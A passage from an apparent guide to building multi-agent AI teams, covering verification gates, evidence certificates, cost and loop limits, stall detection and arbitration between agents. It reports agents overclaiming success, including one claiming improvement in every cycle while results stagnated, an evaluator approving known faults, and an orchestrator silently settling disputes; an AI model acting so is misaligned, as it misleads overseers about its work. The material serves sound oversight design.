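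The experiment also shows how a gate can refuse good work. Every program the builder delivered was correct, but the fresh verifier's tests would have blocked 14 of the 15. Six of these refusals came from a defect in the researchers' software, which ran every test without supplying its inputs, so one common type of test failed on any program. With the defect corrected, the tests would still have blocked eight programs. Only 0.7% of the tests were then wrong, but a single wrong test blocks a program. If such errors are independent, a set of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 12 has about an 8% chance.

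The builder could reject a counterexample that contradicted the specification. In one run it correctly answered that the failures came from how the software called the tests. The refund team's coder makes much the same objection but is wrong. A team therefore needs a way for workers to dispute a refusal, with someone other than the worker deciding the dispute.

### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Liu applies this approach to tasks that produce an answer from tool results, such as a total or a ranking. The rule, called Evidence-Carrying Termination, uses three records.

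The **contract** sets out what a complete answer needs. It lists the slots to fill, the calculations allowed for each, the entities and dates the evidence must cover, and how many pieces of evidence are needed. It also specifies whether a slot may be empty and how much rounding is allowed. The agent doesn't write the contract during the run.

The **ledger** contains a receipt for each tool call. Each receipt identifies the task, the call and the tool. It also records where the value came from, what it covers, and whether the call succeeded and passed validation. The receipt includes hashes, which are short codes computed from the data, to reveal any later change.

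The **certificate** is the agent's request to finish. For each slot, it gives a value, the receipts that support it, and the calculation that gets the value from those receipts. It also includes hashes of the task description and the ledger, which tie it to this task and record.

A program then makes these checks in order:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
2. No records conflict, every required slot is present, and there are no forbidden extras.
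3. Every cited receipt exists, and its tool call succeeded and passed validation.
4. The number of receipts and the entities and dates they cover match the contract.
5. The contract allows the stated calculation with exactly those settings.
6. Repeating the calculation gives the stated value, within the tolerance.

If every check passes for every required claim, the program returns "complete". Otherwise it returns "continue" with a code for the reason. It also returns "continue" after an internal error, so a crash can't cause the work to be approved.

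Suppose the contract for the refund service requires the coder to state how many of the 12 tests pass on the submitted version. Each receipt records a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure, and the only permitted calculation is a sum over 12 receipts. If the coder states 12 but cites the real results, the sum is nine, so check 6 fails. Citing only the nine passes fails check 4, because three receipts are missing. Adding three passes from an earlier version also fails check 4, because those receipts cover the wrong version. Inventing three receipts fails check 3.

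But if the coder honestly states nine, all six checks pass and the program returns "complete", because nine is a fully supported answer to the question and the contract as Liu describes it sets no minimum. The refund team would have to add a separate condition that the number must be 12.

Liu's soundness claim assumes that the contract states the real obligations and that the software recording the tool calls does so faithfully. Under these assumptions, any accepted certificate fills every required slot from valid receipts that cover the right things, and its values can be recalculated. The claim follows from the algorithm, since a certificate can reach "complete" only by passing every check. It doesn't extend to the outside world. If the tests use an outdated list of refund rules, the service can be wrong even when the certificate passes every check. A dishonest recorder could also fabricate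 a consistent ledger, because a hash can be used to detect changes to a record but not to establish whether the record was true originally.

On the recorded tasks, the rule accepted none of the 288 defective records, while the permissive critic accepted 252. Liu also removed the rule's checks one at a time on these tasks. Without the recalculation, the rule accepted all 36 records with an altered value, and without the check for missing slots, it accepted all 36 incomplete answers. Removing the check for forged receipts made no difference, because other checks caught the same records.

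A rule that only checked final outcomes against the correct answers still accepted 144 of the 288 records. Presumably, half of the planted defects spoil the evidence but leave the answer correct. "Unsafe" in this study therefore means that the record doesn't support the answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

Liu also tested live agents on new tasks. Each run started from a saved point where the work was either complete and supported or incomplete but recoverable. The "controller" is the existing agent system that Liu took the permissive critic from, and the "full-trace critic" is the stricter language-model critic.

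| Outcome | Liu's rule | Controller | Full-trace critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early without support, from incomplete starts | 0 of 66 | 40 of 66 | 18 of 66 |
| Refused to stop, from complete starts | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 21 of 66 |
| Completed with support, from all starts | 97 of 132 | 92 of 132 | 64 of 132 |
| Average decision turns | 1.99 | 1.09 | 2.34 |

Liu's rule also used 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller. Neither refused any of the 66 complete starts, so the counts imply that 31 of the incomplete starts ended in supported completion under Liu's rule and 26 under the controller. Liu's rule therefore prevented 40 false endings but produced only five more supported completions. Its other 35 incomplete starts ended without an accepted answer, within a budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls. Such a rule can stop a team from presenting unfinished work as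 finished, but it doesn't make the team able to finish the work.

All of these tasks were synthetic, and the study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model by late-2026 standards. Liu planted the defects in equal numbers, so the rates don't measure how often such defects arise naturally. On three types of defect absent from the first study, Liu's rule made no early stops in 18 runs and the controller made six. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. The greatest practical limit is that somebody has to write a contract for each kind of task, and the list of permitted calculations covers sums, rankings and comparisons but not the reasoning in a legal opinion.

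### Checks that pass when they shouldn't

A faulty verifier is hard to notice because work it wrongly accepts looks like any other success. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two common defects.

A vacuous check passes because the thing it should examine is absent. If a refund test requires that the payment log contain no duplicate payments, a service that pays nobody will pass because its log is empty. In a less obvious case, one of the researchers' own checks was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of genuine citations, so it never examined an invented case from a law report that wasn't on the list. The remedy is to require that the thing exists before checking its properties.

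A self-attested check passes because the worker supplied the value being checked. A verifier that gets the number of payments from the refund service is relying on the code it is testing. It should instead get the number from a source the coders can't control, such as the payment provider's records.

Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for vacuous checks by taking work that met its requirements, damaging it in known ways and counting how often the gate still accepted it. They found 47 faulty gates in their own catalogue of agent loops, all in code that had already passed review. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged versions. The same gates then accepted 23.3% of versions with new kinds of damage, so the earlier zero mostly showed that the researchers had repaired the faults they knew how to look for.

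The owner of the refund service can do the same on a small scale. Somebody takes a working version and breaks one rule at a time, such as by allowing a refund larger than the purchase, a refund to the wrong card, or a duplicate payment. If the 12 tests accept three of 20 broken versions, the gate has a false-accept rate of 15% on those faults. The person who breaks the service should not be the one who wrote the tests, because they would probably choose faults that the tests already cover.

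Retries make an unreliable verifier less effective, because faulty work gets several chances to pass. If a language-model verifier accepts 19.4% of faulty work, as Liu's full-trace critic did (56 of 288), and judges three faulty versions independently, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 48%. A program that reruns the same tests on the same fault will refuse it every time.

### Code, language models and people as verifiers

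| Verifier | Work it suits | Measured errors | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Anything a program can read from files, databases or test results | Liu: accepted 0 of 288 defective records and refused 0 of 36 sound ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues: accepted 23.3% of new kinds of damage | The criteria leave out the fault |
| Language model | Prose, designs and other work that needs interpretation | Liu: accepted 56 of 288 and refused 18 of 36 | It accepts plausible work or refuses sound work |
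| Person | Purpose, taste and unclear requirements | Neither study measured people | The person approves without looking closely |

Code is the obvious choice where a program can read the relevant state. It takes little compute, gives the same answer each time, and no argument can change that answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that requirements that seem to need judgement can usually be reduced to a check in code. A person can notice that the criteria are wrong but has limited attention, as in the AG2 example where a single "approve" cleared three flagged payments.

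A language model is much better than nothing in some settings and worse than nothing in others. Suppose a team makes 100 completion claims, of which 60 are true. With no gate, the owner accepts all of them and 40% of the accepted work is wrong. With a language-model verifier that has the error rates of Liu's full-trace critic:

| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 60 | 40 | 100 |
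| Accepted | 30 | about 8 | about 38 |
| Refused | 30 | about 32 | about 62 |

About 21% of the accepted work is now wrong, roughly half the earlier share, but the verifier has also refused half of the good work. With the earlier costs for the refund service, $200 for accepting faulty work and $11.50 for refusing finished work, the errors cost $8,000 without the gate and about $1,900 with it. If the code were a throwaway draft and a wrong acceptance cost $2, the errors would cost $80 without the gate and about $360 with it. (Both sums leave out the verifier's own charges.)

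The 60% is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. Jarmak reports that one coding model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in 44%, while in Advani's tau2-bench runs an estimated 93% of claims were true. The error rates are just as uncertain, because Liu planted the defects, and natural ones may be easier or harder to detect. In Liu's live test, the same critic refused about a third of the complete cases instead of half.

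A team can also require both a program and a language model to accept the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a model judge can't increase wrong acceptances, however bad the judge is, because the work must still pass the program's check. For the same reason, a worker gains nothing by persuading the judge. But the judge may refuse work that the program rightly accepted, and at the rates above it would refuse half of such work. The combination makes sense for requirements that the program can't check, such as whether the refund service's error messages are clear to customers.

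### A separate agent as evaluator

Many teams use a language-model agent as the verifier and let it run the product as well as read about it. Anthropic describes such a team in an engineering post on harnesses (the software around a model) for building whole applications. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator tests it. The engineer who designed the team had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre.

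Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. In one stage of building a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor. The evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A score below the minimum on any of these fails the stage, and the generator gets a detailed account of the faults.

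This arrangement meets most of the conditions above, but the worker helps write the criteria for judging its own work. It could propose easy ones, and the evaluator's review is the only safeguard against this. A person could approve the list, as Sion and April recommend, but with 27 criteria for one stage, that would soon become tedious.

Separating the roles didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real faults, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgements to disagree with and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable. Even so, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

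Anthropic compared the full team with a single agent on the game-making program, using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The team's game was playable, though the character overlapped with a platform and couldn't get past a large wall. The team cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison covers only one task, judged by the person who designed the team. The planner had also given the team a much more ambitious specification, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

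When Opus 4.6 appeared, the engineer removed the stages and ran the evaluator only after the build. On tasks the new model could do reliably alone, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense. On harder tasks, it still found important gaps. In a music-production program that cost $124 to build, the evaluator reported in one round that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and in the next that the record button didn't capture sound.

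An evaluator can stop being worthwhile as workers improve. With the error rates from the 100-claim refund example, checking saves about $5.90 per claim when 93% of claims are true, before the evaluator's own charges. When 99% are true, checking loses about $4.10 per claim, because wrong refusals then cost more than the evaluator saves by catching the few faults. A team should therefore repeat the calculation whenever it changes models.

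Anthropic has since built a similar evaluator into its Managed Agents service. The user writes a rubric that lists the criteria for success. As Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains, a grader with its own context then checks the product against the rubric and tells the agent which criteria failed. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, reports that in internal tests on generating structured files, the service raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop. That figure is a best case, and it measures the effect of the whole service rather than the grader alone.

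The agent company LangChain reports a larger gain without a separate verifier agent. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, it raised its coding agent's score on a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 without changing the model. The agent had been reviewing its work by rereading it, and the new harness required a verification pass before the agent could declare itself done. LangChain also changed the instructions, gave the agent a map of its environment and added a detector for repeated commands, so the 13.7-point gain can't all be credited to verification. A designer who can't yet add a separate verifier should at least make the worker run the product before it reports success.

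Some work can't be checked by either a program or an agent. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator of the music program could test its buttons but was of little use in judging whether the music was good. For visual design, the engineer at Anthropic wrote criteria for qualities such as originality and coherence, and showed the evaluator examples with detailed scores. This made the grading more consistent, but the generator also adapted to the wording of the criteria, and the phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs toward a similar look. Scores generally rose from one version to the next, yet the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. For work like this, a team can make acceptance depend on the parts it can check, such as whether every link works, and keep the earlier versions so that a person can choose between them.

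## Setting limits that stop the run whatever the agents say

A gate that rejects unfinished work sends the team back to try again. If the agents can't do the work, this cycle can repeat forever. Every run therefore needs at least one hard limit, and a program outside the agents has to enforce it.

### What each limit counts

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Rounds of one agent's loop | The size and price of each turn, and other agents' turns |
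| Time | Minutes from start to stop | How much several agents spend at once |
| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | Charges for tools |
| Money | The recorded bill | Charges that the program doesn't record or that arrive late |
| Delegation depth | Levels of helpers below the first agent | The number of helpers at each level |

A cap on turns is a poor substitute for a cap on tokens, because an agent usually rereads its whole history on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the agent reads about 2.6 million tokens over 50 turns and about 10.1 million over 100. Doubling the turn cap therefore roughly quadruples the number of tokens read, though discounts for repeated text reduce the effect on cost.

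Several limits can apply together. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring exchanges between agents, tracks tokens, tool calls and US dollars, and stops a run when the remaining allowance for any of them reaches zero. It doesn't include model prices, so a dollar limit only works if the application records the charges. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds limits that have little to do with cost, such as a maximum number of irreversible effects. The refund team could use one to restrict how many real payments it makes while testing.

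A hard limit stops the run when a count reaches a set number, so reaching it is never evidence that the work is complete. The 60-turn limit would have stopped the refund team whether none, nine or 12 tests were passing. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a loop that used all its permitted attempts on every run. It stopped exactly as their proof predicted, but it had accomplished nothing because the agent program had been returning empty output.

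A run that reaches its limit may also contain finished work, since agents often keep going after they have produced a correct version. After a hard stop, the owner should run the 12 tests once more to determine whether the service is acceptable. The run's record still gives "turn limit reached" as the reason for stopping.

### How local caps multiply

Suppose an orchestrator may run up to 20 rounds. In each round it makes one model call to plan the work, then calls three workers, each capped at 15 turns. One round can take 1 + 3 × 15 = 46 model calls, so the whole run can take 20 × 46 = 920, even though each limit is modest. At $0.25 a call, the run would cost $230.

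Tool calls multiply the total again. If every worker turn makes one tool call, and the software tries a failing call three times, the 900 worker turns can produce 2,700 tool attempts. This exceeds no local cap, because each cap's count restarts whenever the orchestrator calls a worker.

A shared budget of 200 model calls stops this run 16 calls into the fifth round, at a cost of $50. The first four rounds use the other 184 calls. Up to 195 of the 200 calls can be worker turns, which can make up to 585 tool attempts, so a team whose tools cost money or change something needs a separate budget for tool attempts.

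The total grows faster if workers can start helpers. If each worker can start three helpers per round, again with 15 turns each, the run can take 3,620 calls. With one more level of helpers, it can take 11,720. A depth limit prevents the extra levels, but it doesn't stop an agent from starting 30 helpers instead of three.

Money limits can have the same weakness. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, one agent can give another a credential to spend up to 50 cents on a task. The check at each use doesn't add up what the agent has already spent, so ten charges of 40 cents could all pass. The protocol leaves keeping a total to the software that runs the agents, so a developer who relies on the credential alone has no overall limit.

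### One budget for the whole team

A team can share a budget by drawing on a common counter or by dividing the allowance among its members. *Concordat* divides it. When one agent hands work to another, the program moves allowance from the sender to the receiver, so the two can't spend the same amount twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount. It also kept running after the dollar budget was exhausted. The next release fixed both faults.

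*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that dividing a budget among helpers keeps the whole run within that budget, however many levels of helpers there are. An agent without helpers can't spend more than its own budget. An agent that has helpers must fit its own costs and all their budgets within its budget. So if each helper and the agents below it stay within that helper's budget, the parent and all the agents below it stay within the parent's budget. Repeating this step up to the first agent covers the whole run.

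An orchestrator with 200 calls might keep 20 and give 60 to each of three workers. If one worker runs out, it has to stop even if another has finished with 30 calls unused. A shared counter avoids this waste, but one unproductive worker can then use up everyone's calls.

A shared counter also needs protection when agents work at the same time. Suppose $1.00 is left and three workers check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough for an $0.80 call and makes one, so the team spends $2.40. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reports a test of this pattern in which concurrent agents overshot an unprotected budget in all 30 runs, but in none when only one agent could change the counter at a time.

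The program also has to reserve money before each call, because a check afterwards comes too late to prevent overspending. It reserves a high estimate and releases the difference once the actual cost is known. Khan's default estimate is four to six times the real cost, so the program temporarily reserves $1.00 to $1.50 for a $0.25 call. Even this can be too little for models that reason before answering, since providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the cap on output length doesn't limit.

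Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 agent projects. The cases show that overspending recurs across many frameworks, but not how often it happens, because they came from public reports of problems.

A protected counter isn't enough to enforce a budget across several machines. A worker may send a paid request, receive no reply and return the reserved money to the budget before the request goes through and the provider charges for it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, tie each reservation to one operation, its maximum charge and a key that identifies repeats. Spending stayed within the budget in their tests of crashes, duplicates and late completions.

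### Loops that no limit covers

A program can have limits and still contain a loop that none of them stops. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an infinite agentic loop, a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective limit to stop it. A feedback path leads from the result of one step back to an earlier step. The costly actions may be model calls, tool calls or the work of other agents. State-growing actions lengthen records such as a message history each time they run.

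Their example comes from the open-source project bisheng, whose code includes a wrapper for calling models from the company Moonshot:

1. The program sends the message history to the model.
2. The model returns a reply and a reason for finishing, which may be that it wants to use a tool.
3. If the tool is web search, the program adds the model's request and a tool message to the history.
4. Because the reason for finishing was a tool request, the program returns to step 1 with the longer history.

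The loop ends when the model returns some other reason for finishing. Hou and colleagues don't count this exit as a bound, because it depends on the model's output and nothing guarantees that the output will ever change. The code has no cap on tool calls or iterations and no time limit on the loop. Its "break" instruction exits only the inner loop that goes through the tool requests in one reply, though a reviewer might mistake it for a way out of the whole loop.

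Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such loops without running the code. It translates a project's Python code and framework settings into a common set of facts about loops, calls, growing records, exits and limits. It then builds a graph from these facts and finds its cycles, including those that a framework creates without a visible loop in the code, as when a tester hands work back to a coder. It keeps the cycles that can repeat something costly or make a record grow.

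For each of these, IAL-Scan identifies what decides whether the cycle continues, which may be a fixed rule, a model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a limit applies to the whole cycle. In the refund team, a cap of 15 turns on the coder wouldn't count if the tester's refusal could restart the coder with 15 new turns. A cap on the number of refusals would count, because every trip around the cycle includes a refusal.

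Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects that use agents. It found 340 possible failures, which a language model narrowed to 74. Reviewers confirmed 68 of these as real failures (91.9% precision), spread across 47 projects. The other six cycles had limits that IAL-Scan couldn't recognise because of where they were placed, such as a counter outside the loop. The most common failures were retries without a cap (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14).

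The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but this isn't the share of all agent systems that can run forever, because the sample contains only public Python applications built on eight frameworks. IAL-Scan also excludes loops in which agents make no progress, such as by repeating an argument in new words, when the code doesn't reveal the problem.

The counts also don't show how many failures the scan missed. Reviewers found seven more by checking the alerts of two other methods, but those methods ran only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate, not on the other 6,285. The language-model filter's results also vary between runs. In two repeat runs on the same candidates, it kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. A confirmed failure is code that could loop without limit, but it may never have done so for a real user.

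### Checking configuration files for missing limits

A reviewer can catch simpler omissions by reading an agent's configuration file, which lists its model, tools and settings. In *λ_A*, Qin Liu (2026) translates such files into a lambda calculus, a small formal language that represents programs as functions. A linter then checks them for errors without running them.

From 663 configurations on GitHub, Liu identified six ways in which agents stop:

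| Mechanism | Does it work whatever the agents say? |
|---|---|
| A cap on iterations (found in 86 configurations) | Yes |
| A cap on rounds of conversation | Yes |
| A search for set text in a message | No, an agent has to write the text |
| The framework's own code, as in CrewAI | It depends on that code |
| An end point in a Dify workflow | Only if the workflow is sure to reach it |
| A ban on delegation | No, it only prevents handing work on |

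Liu treats all six as equivalent because each can end the loop. For a hard limit, the difference in the second column is essential.

The lint reports an error for a group chat that has no maximum number of turns, no maximum number of rounds and no test for a closing message. Any one of the three is enough to pass, so a chat that stops only when somebody writes "APPROVE" passes even though its agents may never write the word. A team that adopts the rule should tighten it to always require a maximum number of turns or rounds.

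Another rule separates a clean ending from what Liu calls "forced truncation", in which an agent has no finishing tool and runs until it reaches its cap. On a larger set of 835 configurations, the lint gave 95 a warning for forced truncation and 88 an error for having neither a finishing tool nor any alternative.

Such counts can be too high, because developers often put settings in program code instead of in the configuration file. When Liu checked 50 reported errors of various kinds by hand, only 27 (54%) were real. Precision rose to 96–100% when the lint could also read the Python code. The lint is practical to run on every change, but somebody has to look at the code before treating its errors as faults.

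### Working out the worst case before the run

Once every loop has a cap, the owner can calculate the most a run could cost. In Liu's simplest case, an agent capped at 20 steps, with one $0.01 model call per step, costs at most $0.20. Liu's tests allow two paid calls per step, one to the model and one to a tool, which doubles the maximum.

The calculation is harder when a failed check can send work back to an earlier step and restore its attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a limit for this case. Each step has a maximum number of attempts, *m*, and a gate that judges every attempt. The whole run has a maximum number of repair rounds, *R*. The total number of attempts is then at most

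(*R* + 1) × (the sum of *m* over all steps).

Suppose the refund work has two repair steps, each allowed four attempts, and a final check allowed two, for a total of ten. If the final check can send the work back twice, the run can make at most 3 × 10 = 30 attempts. If each attempt can take up to 15 turns at $0.25 per turn, the run can cost at most $112.50. The owner can calculate this before the run starts and may decide that sending the work back once is enough, which lowers the maximum to $75.

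The proof tracks two numbers, the repair rounds left and the attempts left in the current round. The refund run starts with two repair rounds and ten attempts. Every attempt lowers the number of attempts left by at least one. A repair can raise that number back to ten, but it uses up a repair round, and repair rounds are never added. The run can therefore refill its attempts at most twice before it has to stop.

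The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every call to a worker or a gate ends, so something else must stop a call that hangs.
- The run isn't waiting for a person's approval, which could take forever.
- One counter of repair rounds covers the whole run, and no repair resets it.
- The counter survives a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues read it from the saved record, because a counter in memory would return to zero after every restart.

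A separate repair limit for each step, though the natural design, can fail to stop the run. Two steps could keep sending work back to each other while each still had repairs left, and the run would never end even though every declared limit held.

The formula limits the number of attempts, but one slow attempt can still waste hours. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore add a time limit and reserve part of it for a handover. With a limit of 60 minutes and a reserve of five, the worker must stop after 55 minutes and can use the last five to write down what it tried, so the handover fits within the owner's limit. A gate that has started may finish its check even if the time limit has passed, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. If the gate has its own limit of ten minutes, the run can last up to 70 minutes.

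### Limits that exist only on paper

All these calculations assume that the program enforces the limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that theirs didn't. All 69 loops in their catalogue declared a time limit, but the program checked it only before starting an attempt. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for over 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it. AutoGen's time limit has a similar gap, because it takes effect only after an agent finishes its response.

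The fault had hidden a second one, which was that most of the time limits were too short. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, but the researchers measured 31 turns by real agents and found a median of 48.3 seconds. At that speed, an enforced limit of 60 seconds would usually have stopped a run by its second attempt. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration worker used in testing took 0.4 seconds. The researchers now allow 90 seconds per attempt, just above the 75th percentile of the measured turns, plus the reserve for the handover.

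For each limit, they recommend asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the code meant to enforce it. If none would, the limit may not actually be enforced. The refund team could set a cap of three turns, give the agents a task that needs ten, and confirm that the run stops at three.

### Detecting that nothing is improving

A hard limit has to leave room for difficult work, so it stops a hopeless run late. A no-progress rule can stop it sooner by ending the run after a set number of attempts in a row without a change. In the loops that Bhardwaj and colleagues built, a run with a cap of ten attempts and a no-progress window of three stops after attempt 3 if nothing changes, or after attempt 7 if the last change comes at attempt 4. Four tests with a scripted worker all matched the prediction. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well the rule suits real agents.

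A rule for stopping a stalled run should be based on shared state, such as files, databases and test results, rather than the conversation. Two agents can restate the same disagreement in new words every turn without changing the code. Magentic-One's stall counter relies on the orchestrator to recognise a stall from the messages, but a program can detect it by comparing the files.

In the refund run where nobody could decide, the code didn't change after turn 54. A window of four turns would have stopped the run at turn 58, at a total cost of $14.50. That is only $0.50 less than with the limit of 60 turns. But if the owner had left the same argument running overnight without a limit, the window would have cut the argument's cost from $180 to $1.

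It's better to stop the team after a set number of test runs without a new highest score than to wait until the files stop changing, because agents can keep changing files without making progress. Cursor's old system saved 68,000 changes in two hours while its conflicts piled up, and a rule based on file changes would have let it continue. Two agents can also undo each other's edits. Suppose the refund service passes 7, 9, 8, 9, 8 and 9 tests after successive changes. Every result differs from the one before, but none after the second is a new best.

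A limit can also stop an agent too early, while it is still reading. An investigation may need 20 turns before the first edit, and a window of four turns would end it before then. For such work, the team can count useful findings in a shared record as progress, or start the window only after the first edit.

A no-progress rule also has to compare the files after each attempt with their state just before that attempt. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, six of the runners (the programs that start the agents) compared the files with a copy made before the first attempt. Once any attempt had changed a file, every later attempt looked productive, so the rule could never trigger.

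### When agents judge their own progress

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested whether an agent can tell if its latest change helped. They used an open-ended task whose result depended on simulated users. In each cycle, the agent changed the product and then stated whether the change was an improvement. A separate program, which the agent could not access, measured how the users responded.

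The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A no-progress counter that relied on these claims would have reset every cycle and never stopped the run. When the agent's verdict also decided which changes to keep, the loop accepted everything, and later changes lowered the result by 19% from its best.

A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. Park and Choi gave a language model the full product, the latest changes and the history of its own verdicts. Of the cycles it accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the product contained everything needed to check it, the same judge accepted no false progress. The judge failed on the first task because the evidence it needed was in the users' behaviour, which it had no access to.

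The measurement helped mainly by deciding which changes to keep. The agent averaged 110.0 when it received only "accepted" or "rejected", and 113.0 when it also received the users' numbers. A team can therefore hide the details of the measurement from the agents with little loss, which makes it harder for them to work toward the measure alone.

This preliminary draft reports a small pilot that has not yet been extended to other models and tasks. The work was prompted by a real deployment that ran for 61 cycles over six weeks, in which the agent judged its own work and accepted every evaluated cycle while the real outcomes stagnated. The deployment is a single case without a comparison group, but it matches the experiment.

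For the refund service, a program can measure progress by counting the passing tests, without asking the coder. If the owner instead asked the team to reduce customers' complaints, the no-progress rule would need the complaint records, because neither the code nor the conversation would show whether complaints had fallen. Its window would also have to be long enough for customers to use each new version.

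## Choosing who settles a disagreement between agents

A hard limit can end an argument between agents, but it leaves the disputed question for the arbiter to settle. When the turn limit stopped the refund team after six turns of argument, the owner still didn't know whether the coder or the tester was right about the three failures.

### Disputes that a test can settle

Many disagreements don't need an arbiter. When the coder blames the test environment for the failures and the tester blames the code, a program can build a fresh copy of the environment and rerun the three tests there. If they still fail, damage to the old environment wasn't the cause. A mistake in the instructions for building the environment would survive the rebuild, so somebody should also run a version of the code that is known to pass. At $0.25 a turn, the two runs cost $0.50, and the six turns of argument cost $1.50.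 The agents should state beforehand which result would prove them wrong, or the loser may explain the result away.

Testing cannot settle some disputes. If a customer asks for $40 twice, testing the code cannot show whether the owner wants the second request paid. Agents may also disagree about which of two designs is easier to maintain, even when both pass every test.

If the designer names no arbiter, whichever agent receives both opinions will probably settle the disagreement itself. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines how models respond to conflicting instructions of equal authority. In a re-scoring done as a robustness check, 47% of valid responses followed one side, 29% compromised, 22% dealt with the two instructions separately and 2% refused. More than half of the compromises leaned toward one side. An orchestrator that receives two contradictory messages may therefore choose between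 them without the owner learning of the dispute. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends either a written rule about whose view prevails on each kind of task or an agent whose only job is arbitration.

### Six ways to decide

Suppose the refund service stores each request for a while so that it can recognise a repeat and not pay it twice. Both coders want to store requests for 24 hours. The tester has read the payment provider's documentation and knows that repeats can arrive for up to 72 hours. Of the five repeated requests in an average week, two arrive after more than 24 hours, and one of those two after more than 48. Each repeat that the service fails to recognise costs $40. (These figures are invented too.)

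| Who or what decides | How | Likely answer | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each agent votes once | 24 hours | $80 |
| Required consensus | The agents talk until they agree | 48 hours, if they meet in the middle | $40 |
| A judge | A new agent reads the arguments and rules | 24 or 72 hours | $80 or $0 |
| A representative | The orchestrator consults the others and writes the team's conclusion | Probably 24 hours | $80 |
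| The agent with relevant expertise | The tester decides alone | 72 hours | $0 |
| An outside check | A program sends repeats at different ages to the provider's test system | 72 hours | $0 |

The last two do better in this example because one agent has a decisive fact. If the tester had misread the documentation, the vote would have protected the team from the tester's mistake.

The best count of what designers actually choose comes from Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*. They reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate, in which several agents argue about the same task over more than one round, and found 151 distinct designs. They call the holder of the final decision the "authority":

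| Authority | Share of 151 designs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | 52.3% | The system combines the agents' positions |
| Judge | 39.1% | A designated agent reviews the debate and decides |
| Hybrid | 4.0% | The group tries first, and a judge steps in after a tie or a failure to agree |
| Other | 4.6% | For example, the user decides, or the system takes one particular agent's answer |

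Only 97 designs specify how the authority reaches its decision. Of these, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% require consensus. In 13.4%, a judge weighs the arguments, and the rest use scores, weighted votes or averages. Designers tend to choose votes for mathematics and other tasks with one right answer, and judges for tasks such as medical diagnosis or assessing a text.

These percentages measure popularity. Motger and colleagues conclude that the field settled on its usual design by convention, with few systematic comparisons. Their search ended in July 2025 and covered only debates among AI agents about language tasks, so it provides little evidence about commercial agent teams that write software.

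### Votes, consensus and judges on the same tasks

Kaesberg's master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (December 2024), is one of the few direct comparisons of decision rules. Kaesberg had three agents discuss each question and changed only the rule for deciding. The agents all ran on the same model, Llama 3, but played different experts.

Under the voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds, wrote their final answers and voted. A tie led to another round. Under the consensus rules, each agent in turn agreed or disagreed with the previous answer, and the discussion ended once enough agents agreed. The judge was a new, neutral agent that read the three final answers and wrote its own.

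Kaesberg tested two versions of Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters (8B) and one with 70 billion (70B). The scores below are percentages. The voting and consensus scores are each averaged over three rules, and the last column gives the score of a single 70B agent that reasoned step by step without discussion.

| Task | 8B vote | 8B judge | 8B consensus | 70B vote | 70B judge | 70B consensus | 70B alone |
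|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 33.5 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Expert science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| Reading a text (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 57.2 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 65.7 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
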